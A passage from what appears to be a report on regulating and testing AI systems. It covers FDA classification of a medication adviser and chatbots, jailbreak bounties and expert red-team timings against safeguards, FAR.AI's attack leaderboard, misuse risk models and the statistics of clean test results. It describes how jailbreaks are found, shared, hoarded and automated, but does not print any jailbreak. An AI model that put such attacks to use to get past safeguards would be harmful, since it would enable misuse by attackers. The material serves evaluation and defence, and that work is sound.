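The adviser as described is a device. It directs the nurse to a particular dose, and in the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to check its advice. The adviser's warnings about drug interactions could fall outside the device rules if it took them from current, reliable sources and showed the nurse where they came from.

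The software seems most likely to be Class II, since the FDA has put simpler dose calculators in that class, but the company would probably need to file a De Novo request. A dosing error could kill a patient, so the software belongs in IEC 62304 class C unless something outside it reliably catches the error. It also needs Enhanced documentation.

Now suppose that a clinician reviews every answer before anyone acts on it, and nothing else changes. The adviser still gives a single dose with no explanation, so it probably remains a class II device with Enhanced documentation. Its IEC 62304 class may fall, because the review is a protection outside the software. If the company also redesigns the adviser to offer several options, with the patient data and source behind each one, and limits it to non-urgent decisions, the software could stop being a device and would then need no device class or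 documentation level.

The redesigned adviser could still be dangerous. The FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Suppose the adviser gives a harmful dose once in 10,000 queries. Clinicians would have to catch 96% of these errors to reduce the rate to the 1 in 250,000 in the earlier example. The hospital could measure the share they catch by planting errors among the adviser's answers in a simulation. But if the adviser no longer counts as a device, the FDA will not require this kind of test before it goes on sale.

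Finally, suppose the public uses the original adviser directly. The FDA says that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, such as a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The adviser might stay in Class II or move to Class III, depending on whether special controls could make it safe enough for people with no medical training. The software gradings would not change, because they are already at their strictest.

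| Version of the adviser | Device class | IEC 62304 class | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses act on one dose immediately | Probably II | C | Enhanced |
| A clinician reviews each answer | Probably II | C, or lower if the review is reliable | Probably Enhanced |
| A clinician reviews sourced options, with time to check | None, if it meets all four criteria | Only if the maker chooses to use the standard | None |
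| The public uses it directly | II or III | C | Enhanced |

A public version might answer a hundred times as many questions as the hospital's, but neither software grading would reflect this, because both are based on the severity of a failure and leave out N, the exposure in the residual risk formula.

### Chatbots with no declared medical purpose

Intended use makes classification manageable because it limits the tasks that the maker and the regulator must assess. FDA rules define it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say or how they design or distribute the product, so a disclaimer does not always settle the matter. A company that called its chatbot "not for medical use" while advertising it to people with diabetes would have a weak case that the chatbot was not intended for medical use.

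A general chatbot is harder to classify. Its maker may honestly offer it for writing, coding and everyday questions, knowing that some users will ask about their medicines. Under the current definition, that knowledge alone would probably not make the chatbot a device. If the same company sold a version as a medication adviser for patients, that version would be a device, even if it used the same model.

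The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI in medicine. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency describes as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper is about medical devices, so it does not bring every general chatbot under FDA control. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper lists the uncertain limits of intended use among the risks of these devices.

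Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering two scales of risk, one for what the software does and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the steps on the first scale, from giving information, through directing a user's action and acting under supervision, to acting alone. The maker would need more evidence for software that is more independent or whose errors have more serious consequences. The medication adviser would rank high on consequences from the start, and would move up the first scale if the hospital let it order drugs.

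The FDA is also considering a "competency-based" approach, modeled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the product on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* adds that the FDA would evaluate the final product, not just the model inside it. The comparison with doctors has limits because a model that passes an exam may still fail when a user rewords the same question.

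A regulator could instead classify chatbots by foreseeable use, meaning what people are likely to do with them whatever the maker says. A patient who takes a harmful dose on a chatbot's advice suffers the same injury whether or not the maker intended it to give medical advice. Chatbot companies can often learn from their records what users ask, so they may foresee medical uses better than a traditional device maker could. A general chatbot can also reach far more people than a specialised product, possibly without any medical review.

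The main objection is that almost any use of a general chatbot is foreseeable. People also look up doses in search engines and textbooks, and a rule that made all of these medical devices would be unworkable. A chatbot company might respond by refusing every medical question, which would harm people who have no easy access to a doctor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of two scales but wants the FDA to leave out tools that do not meet the legal definition of a device. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received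 more than 500 comments, with a wide range of advice.

Foreseeable use seems a better guide to what a developer should test than to which products need a licence. The FDA's documentation levels already use it this way, since a product comes under the rules because of its intended use, but its maker must then consider foreseeable misuse. Without its product becoming a device, a chatbot company could likewise measure how often people ask for doses, test the chatbot's answers as seriously as the maker of a medical product would, and add safeguards where the answers are poor. A regulator could require this only for uses above a certain volume or severity, although it would need to choose the threshold and might need new legal powers.

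### Retesting after an update

A device maker normally needs further FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA can also require the company to meet performance standards and to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended.

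For AI products, such a plan should describe each change, how the maker will test it and what new risks it could bring. The medication adviser's maker might plan to add new drugs every month. It could commit to rerunning a fixed set of dosing questions each time, adding questions about the new drugs, and cancelling the update if the error rate exceeded an agreed limit. A plan to open the adviser to the public would not qualify, because that would change its intended use.

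Fixed tests work less well when the underlying model changes. The FDA recommends regression testing, in which the maker reruns tests the software has already passed to look for unintended effects. Engineers can often trace which parts of ordinary software a change could affect and test only those. But retraining a language model can change unrelated answers, so the maker has little basis for skipping any old tests and also needs to try new attacks.

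The adviser's maker may not control the change, because another company may supply the model. The discussion paper suggests that a model developer could give the FDA a confidential file about its model for device makers to rely on. Applied Clinical Trials reports that this file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe. The adviser's maker could ask its supplier to keep the tested version available until the maker had finished testing the new one.

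A test result applies to the version tested, so the FDA recommends that a submission list any differences between the tested and released software, with an assessment of how they could affect safety. It also recommends repeating cybersecurity tests after release at intervals that suit the risk, for example once a year. If the adviser's model changed every month, an annual test would cover only one version in twelve. It would be better to rerun the fixed tests after every update and bring back human attackers whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards changed substantially.

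Post-market surveillance can find problems that these tests miss. Device makers must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices. Katten notes that makers of generative AI devices may also need to monitor the underlying model. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests that the FDA's ideas for pre-market review fit its existing processes, but that some post-market controls may need new legal authority.

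Surveillance is much better at detecting a sudden deterioration than at confirming a very low failure rate. If an update made the adviser give a harmful dose once in 1,000 queries, the hospital would have about 100 cases a year to notice. If the rate were once in 250,000, the hospital would expect one case every two and a half years, and the model might change thirty times before then.

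## Attacker effort as a measure of testing depth

Assurance levels and device classes both start from the harm a failure could cause. When the danger is deliberate misuse, a developer can instead test until it can show that the system resists an attacker with a stated amount of skill, time and money. The potential harm still determines how strong that attacker should be, but testers then have a measurable target. Governments have certified security products this way for decades, and the EU requires a related kind of test from its most important financial firms.

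### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory looks for vulnerabilities in the product and tries to exploit them. The standard defines five levels of this testing, which differ in how closely the evaluators examine the product and how strong an attacker it must withstand.

| Level | What the evaluators mainly work from | Attacker the product must withstand | Lowest score allowed for any workable attack |
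|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public information on known vulnerabilities | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Design documents as well | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Source code as well | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | The same material, searched methodically | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same material, with the most demanding search | High | 25 |

The scores measure attack potential, which is the effort an attack takes. Evaluators rate each attack on five factors and add up the points. They might score a hypothetical attack on a shop's payment terminal as follows.

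| Factor | Range of scores | The attack on the terminal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate: a few weeks with the terminal | 4 |
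| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Specialised tools | 4 |
| Total | | | 21 |

If the evaluators find no easier attack, the terminal meets AVA_VAN.4 but fails AVA_VAN.5. One easy attack is enough to fail a product, no matter how many harder ones it resists. The points are a convention, so a score of 20 does not mean an attack is twice as hard as one that scores 10.

The scheme gives evaluators a reason to stop testing. At AVA_VAN.3 they need not pursue an attack that would take several experts six months, and if they come across one, they record it as a residual vulnerability. Someone still has to choose the level, and that choice depends on the stakes. The EU's certification scheme uses AVA_VAN.1 or 2 for its "substantial" grade and the top three levels for its "high" grade.

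### Twelve weeks inside a bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, has supervisors select the firms that must undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least once every three years. By default these are the systemically important banks, the largest payment and electronic-money firms, clearing houses, central securities depositories, and the largest trading venues and insurers. Supervisors can exempt one of these firms or add another, depending on its importance to the financial system and the technology it uses.

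An outside intelligence firm first works out who would plausibly attack this bank, and how. The testers then play those attackers against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a handful of staff know about the test. Real criminals may have longer than twelve weeks, so when the testers get stuck, the staff who know can give them a "leg-up", such as access they would probably have gained in time. Afterwards the testers and the bank's defenders go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan for repairs.

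The bank does not pass or fail the test. The twelve weeks are a minimum for the testers' effort, whereas a Common Criteria level is a minimum for the attack the product withstood. AI developers mostly report how much effort their testers put in. Two people working full time through a twelve-week attack phase would put in about 960 hours, close to the 1,000 hours that Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 bounty, but neither figure measures how much effort the next attacker would need.

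### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Anthropic counted its testers' hours. Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks of a model guarded by classifiers, which screened requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted about 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

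The company estimated hours from its usage logs by dividing time into fixed-length blocks and counting every block in which a tester had used the system. It calibrated the estimate with a survey of the testers, who were paid $50 per response regardless of the hours they reported. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may have overstated their hours, and they use a cautious headline figure of "over 3,000".

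The testers tried to get ten forbidden questions answered and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The most successful tester got full-detail answers to six questions, counting all of that tester's reports together. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers. More than 30 reports showed success on the easiest question and four on the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have produced a different verdict.

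In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later system to the public for a week. It counted 339 participants and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline.

The second system therefore broke after fewer hours of testing, both in total and per person (about 11 hours, against 26 for each active tester in the bounty). The second crowd may have been more skilled or luckier, but the systems also differed. The first system, on which testers spent the 4,720 hours, was a prototype that nobody used. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to sell. The second covered only chemical weapons, and by then Sharma and colleagues had built classifiers that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, so the public probably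 faced a more permissive system.

### How long experts need

The time one skilled team takes to succeed is a measure closer to the Common Criteria. AISI has reported this for several systems, including the two that took 10 minutes and more than 7 hours. In the shorter test, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while the longer test required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares times across subjects, reporting 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

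The figures from 2026 are no higher, though they concern hacking, where safeguards have to let through a lot of legitimate work. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

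Such a jailbreak can be scored as if it were an attack on a smart card. An attack that takes one expert less than a day and requires only public information, standard equipment and easy access gets 6 points for expertise and 1 for opportunity. A product with a 7-point weakness would fail every AVA_VAN level. If the expert had also relied on confidential documents from the developer, the score would be 10, just enough for the product to pass AVA_VAN.2. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, because a company that hosts its model can watch for attackers and patch the flaw, while a smart card maker can't fix the cards it has already sold. Even so, safeguards that AI developers regard as strong would rank near the bottom of a scale that other industries already use.

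### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Expert time is scarce and hard to compare between teams, so the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of an automated search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models in July 2026. Each attack combined several known techniques. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking).

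| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Attacker skill made a large difference. Three in four of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with about one in 16 random attacks, even though the expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model. The counts are probably too low, because the automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the successful answers that human reviewers identified.

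The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch statement, cautions that they measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound calculated from the failed attempts, so it depends on how many attacks FAR.AI ran as well as on how good the safeguards are. A model's average can also hide a weakness in one area, as with Grok, whose figure fell to $24 for hacking alone.

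FAR.AI did not use adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left them out because of their cost, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The two clean results therefore show resistance only to an attacker who works through a fixed list. GPT-5.5 also withstood all 1,500 attacks in an earlier round, a few months after AISI's experts had broken a version of it in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference, but people who can learn from a refusal are also a harder test. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives an estimate of weeks for a determined expert to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That is longer than AISI's figures, and it may reflect safeguards that the companies had already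 repaired after earlier tests.

### From effort to residual risk

Six hours or six weeks of attacker effort means little until someone works out how many attackers would put in that much. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer is worried about novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

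The developer first has specialists write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need to make. Each red teamer then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the answers obtained against the hours spent. Banning red teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The penalty is the time it takes to get a new account, as measured by a separate team.

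The next step turns hours into a chance of success. Let p(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after t hours of work with an assistant that refuses nothing. If the safeguards take E hours to get past, the novice needs t + E hours to reach the same point:

p_safeguarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t)

In this model, safeguards make attacks take longer than some attackers are willing to spend, but they do not make attacks impossible. To get the expected harm per year, the developer averages the chance of success over all attackers, based on how long each is willing to spend, and multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage per success. The developer then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant. This is the earlier formula R = N × p × H, except that p now depends on something testers can measure.

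Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use the technology company's public agent for a serious cyber attack, most of them give up quickly, and each success does $10 million of damage. All the figures are invented. The last column assumes that the safeguards take 200 hours to get past.

| Attackers per year | Hours each will spend | Chance of success without the agent | With the agent, no safeguards | With the agent and safeguards |
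|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 300 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Expected successes per year | | 1.9 | 16.5 | 3.4 |
| Expected harm per year | | $19 million | $165 million | $34 million |

Someone with 300 hours spends 200 on the jailbreak and has 100 left for the attack, so they have the same 1% chance of success as someone with 100 hours and no safeguards to defeat. Releasing the agent without safeguards would add $146 million a year to the harm that happens anyway. Releasing it with safeguards adds $15 million, all from the ten most determined people. A developer that finds $15 million too high would gain nothing from more protection against casual attackers. It would have to make the jailbreak take many hundreds of hours or find another way to stop those ten people.

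Testing supplies only one of the numbers in this calculation. Specialists have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do, with few past cases to go on. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) deals with the uncertainty more directly. Its method, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI, uses four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of the attack works, and the damage per success. Specialists use evidence such as test scores to estimate a most likely value and a range for each factor, first without AI and then with it. A computer then draws values from those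 ranges many times and combines the results. The output is a statement such as "a 10% chance that damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

Uncertainty about the number of attempts and the damage per success can easily outweigh the test result. If the example might involve anywhere from 300 to 3,000 attempts, and each success might cause $3 million to $30 million in damage, then the safeguarded agent adds between $1.35 million and $135 million in harm a year. That hundredfold range remains even if the testers have measured the 200 hours exactly, so another month of red teaming would not narrow it. The repeated draws show how unlikely the two extremes are.

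Dividing an attack into stages shows how imperfect safeguards can still help. Sharma and colleagues took the success rate of their best tester, who got six good answers out of ten, and applied it to a project in which the attacker needs help at every step. If each step has an independent 60% chance of a full answer, the chance of ten in a row is about 0.6%. Even allowing for partial answers, they found that safeguards could cut the benefit to an attacker by several orders of magnitude in long projects. They describe the model as illustrative, and independence is its weakest assumption, because a method that gets one step answered will often work on the next. An attacker can also look up a missing step elsewhere.

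### Where attackers differ from testers

All these calculations assume that the hours testers need help predict the hours attackers will need. There are good reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that attackers will need more time than testers and others that they will need less.

The most serious problem with measuring attacker effort is that attackers share what they find. Red teamers measure the effort of discovering a jailbreak, but a person who copies one from a forum skips that effort. Smart-card evaluators in Europe deal with this by scoring an attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it, and AI testers could easily do the same. AISI's 10-minute result was in effect a repeat, since the method was already public. If a working jailbreak for the public agent circulated for one month of the year, and a twelfth of the attempts therefore met no barrier, the added harm would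 rise from $15 million to about $26 million.

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release and respond quickly. The developer in their example pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when the price falls within a novice's reach, and retrains its safeguards every day. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak became available, because novices still had long projects to finish. A developer that could fix the flaw or restrict access within one month would act in time. This is a reasonable defence against slow attacks, such as making a weapon, but Clymer and colleagues concede that it does not work when an attacker can do the damage within days. It also depends on the developer learning about the jailbreak. The Cognitive Revolution interview compares new jailbreaks of the strongest models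 to secret software flaws, which their finders have reason to hoard. Fewer people can use a hoarded jailbreak, but it stays unpatched because the developer does not know about it.

Automation also undermines the measure, because a program can do searching that would otherwise take an attacker hours. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier figures for expert hours may therefore overstate how much expert time the same attack would take now. Defenders also automate their searches. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue after release. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, which is far more than Clymer's novice could afford but within reach of a government or a large criminal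 group. An attacker might not need to spend that much, because one jailbreak is enough, whereas OpenAI was trying to find every one it could.

A skill gap between testers and attackers usually makes the test result cautious. AISI's testers are experts, so if the worry is about novices, seven expert hours may correspond to a much longer effort. But nobody has published how much longer novices take. The example assumes that safeguards an expert can defeat in 7 hours would take a novice 200, which makes the novice nearly 30 times slower. That may be true, and the estimate of $15 million depends on it. If novices needed only twice as long as experts, the safeguards would take up 14 hours of a project lasting hundreds and remove little of the risk. A developer could measure the difference by paying novices to try, but the work would be slow and mostly unsuccessful, which is probably why testers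 prefer to hire experts.

An average also hides the fastest attackers. If one attacker in ten could get past the agent's safeguards immediately and the others still needed 200 hours, the added harm would nearly double, to about $28 million. The safety case requires red teamers to be more competent on average than novice attackers, which is not enough if a few novices are gifted. Even expert testers may be less capable than a foreign intelligence service. Criminals can also do things that law-abiding testers cannot, such as buying stolen accounts. Gleave considers account bans a weak defence for now because resellers make them cheap to get around, so a developer should be wary of adding many hours to its estimate of attacker effort because of bans.

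Attackers can also switch to another company's model, which red teamers hired to break one system cannot do. This matters because the calculation subtracts the harm that would happen without the assistant. If a rival agent is equally capable and anyone can jailbreak it for $58, the 1,000 attackers already have an unguarded assistant, and the baseline is $165 million rather than $19 million. The company's own release then adds almost no harm, whatever its safeguards. That may accurately describe one company's contribution, but two companies could each cite the other's weak safeguards to excuse their own. A regulator that accepted such calculations would need to set the baseline itself, for example by assuming that every comparable model was properly guarded.

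## What a clean test result proves

Measuring attacker effort works best when testers eventually break the system. If they don't find the failure they were looking for, the developer has a clean result. In the earlier example, the hospital's testers put 5,000 queries to the medication adviser and saw no harmful dose. That result puts an upper limit on the true rate of harmful doses, but the limit is higher than the hospital might hope.

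### The bound from zero failures

Suppose the adviser gives a harmful dose with probability p on each query, and the outcome of one query has no bearing on the next. It gets through one query safely with probability 1 − p, and through n queries with probability

P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)^n

If the failure rate per query, p, is 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 queries comes out clean 59% of the time and a test of 2,100 about 12% of the time.

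To find an upper bound, statisticians work out how high p could be before a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the exact 95% bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

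| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.574%, or 1 in 174 | 1 in 173 |
| 2,100 | 0.143%, or 1 in 701 | 1 in 700 |
| 5,000 | 0.060%, or 1 in 1,670 | 1 in 1,667 |

The hospital's 5,000 clean queries are therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,670, which is 150 times its target of 1 in 250,000. At that rate, the adviser would give about 60 harmful doses a year. Lowering the bound to the target would take about 749,000 clean queries, or seven and a half years of the hospital's normal use. Even then, the bound would apply only to queries like those in the test.

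Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in trials. AI developers could report the same bound without running more tests.

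### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound shows which failure rates a test makes implausible. A developer deciding about release may want to know something else, which is how much more confident the test should make it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses, one in which the system fails at an unacceptable rate and one in which it fails at an acceptable rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the bad system divided by the chance of getting it from the good one:

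likelihood ratio = ((1 − p_bad) / (1 − p_good))^n

The odds that a system is bad after a clean test are the odds before the test multiplied by a ratio, which is the chance that a bad system would pass divided by the chance that a good one would. If a bad system fails 1 in 1,000 trials and a good one fails 1 in 2,000, the ratio after 520 clean trials is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the chance of a bad system at 44%, down from 50%.

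Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed for a larger shift. Kaur again assumes that a good system fails half as often as a bad one.

| Standard of evidence | Bad rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a bad system fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A bad system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
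| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The required number of trials is inversely proportional to the failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for a clean run to reduce the odds tenfold if the bad rate is 1 in 100. None of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has more than 2,100 items, so if the bad rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on the largest would be enough to halve the odds but not to reduce them tenfold.

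Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the bad rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Repackaging the same scores cannot raise this ceiling. A developer can sometimes get around it by counting a more common event, such as a partly harmful answer, but must then show how that event relates to the harm it cares about.

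These numbers depend on how far apart the two hypothesized failure rates are. If a good system failed a tenth as often as a bad one, a tenfold shift at 1 in 1,000 would take 2,558 clean trials instead of 4,602. A developer should therefore choose both rates before the test, so that it can't later pick a pair that makes its result look stronger.

The same method shows that one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the bad rate is low enough. For 520 trials, Kaur finds that the two are equally strong at a bad rate of about 1 in 750. At 1 in 1,000, a clean result lowers the odds that the system is bad by a factor of 1.3, while a single failure raises them by a factor of 1.5. At 1 in 100,000, a clean result barely changes the odds, while a single failure doubles them. For 2,100 trials, the two are equally strong at about 1 in 3,000.

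Above the crossover, a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure, but once a bad system's failure rate exceeds roughly 1 in 375, both results point towards safety. At 1 in 100, a clean sheet lowers the odds that the tested system is bad nearly fourteenfold, and a single failure lowers them nearly sevenfold, because a bad system should have failed about five times in 520 trials. This comparison concerns only the failure rate. If testers get a model to produce a working plan for a catastrophe and can reproduce the result, they have shown that it has the ability, and no number of clean trials can disprove that.

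### Bounding one model and comparing two

Showing that a new model is safer than the old one takes much more testing than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%. On the 520 prompts in AdvBench, testers would expect about five failures from the old model and two or three from the new one, and chance could easily hide or reverse that difference. Kaur estimates that this comparison would detect the improvement only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model, whereas 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to show with 95% confidence that one model's failure rate is below 1%.

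Even if a new model never fails in testing, the result may not show that it is safer than the old one. Suppose the old model fails three times and the new one never fails in the same number of tests. If the two were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either model, so all three would come from the old one one time in eight. The old model would have to fail at least five times before that chance dropped below 5%.

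The developer must also measure both models the same way, because a larger sample can't correct an unfair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the medical analogy of researchers who compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it gave attackers one attempt per request against the new model and several against the old.

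### The cost of a wrong release

Kaur's table leaves open which standard of evidence a developer should meet. The stakes supply part of the answer. Let L, the loss ratio, be the cost of releasing a bad system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a good one, and let O be the odds before the test that the system is bad. Release is the better bet when the odds after the test are no higher than 1/L. The likelihood ratio of the clean result must therefore be no higher than

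threshold = 1 / (L × O)

The shop and the hospital can both use this rule. The exposure and the harm per failure below come from the earlier example, and the other figures are invented. In both cases a good system fails half as often as a bad one. Even a good adviser would still mean five harmful doses a year at the hospital, which might accept them if the adviser prevented more errors than it caused.

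| | Shop assistant | Medication adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Bad failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a wrong release, over one year | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of a needless delay | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss ratio (L) | 2 | 10 |
| Clean trials needed from even odds | 138 | 46,049 |
| If the odds are 4 to 1 that the system is bad | 413 | 73,773 |
| If the odds are 4 to 1 that it is good | None | 18,325 |

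The shop could finish its test in an afternoon. The hospital's 5,000 clean queries reduce even odds only to 0.78, when it needs 0.1.

The cost of an error has a small direct effect on the number of trials, which depends on the logarithm of the loss ratio L. If each harmful dose cost ten times as much, L would rise to 100 and the hospital would need 92,097 clean queries, only twice as many. High stakes require more testing mainly because they make rarer failures matter. If the hospital responded to the higher cost by requiring a failure rate ten times lower, so that a wrong release still cost $500,000 a year, it would need 460,514 clean queries.

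The rule uses only two possible failure rates, so it can allow a release too early. The shop would release its assistant after 138 clean conversations, although the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 1 in 47. If the shop thought a rate that high was plausible before testing, it should include it in the calculation.

### What counts as one trial

All these figures assume independent trials, but testers rarely write every prompt from scratch. They may reword one idea 25 times. If the model resists the idea in one wording, it will probably resist it in most of the others, so 25 clean answers to these prompts give less information than 25 clean answers to unrelated prompts.

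Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 prompts and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

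With 153 in the formula, the upper bound is 1 in 52 instead of 1 in 174. This correction is rough because the design effect describes how much an average varies, not the chance of seeing zero failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between families. For the same 520 prompts, it gives a bound of about 1 in 86, which is lower than 1 in 52 but still about twice the uncorrected figure.

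Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.74 among maths problems made from the same template, but only 0.037 among coding tasks from the same software project. At the higher correlation, a test with ten templates and ten problems from each has a design effect of nearly 8, so its 100 problems give as much information as about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Neither benchmark measures safety, so a developer would need to measure the correlation among its own prompts.

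Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because if the model never fails, the results don't vary between families. Qiu instead estimates it from earlier results, and ten previous submissions were enough to plan the coding benchmark for a typical new submission. A safety team could similarly run its prompts on an older model that sometimes fails, although the correlation might differ in the new model.

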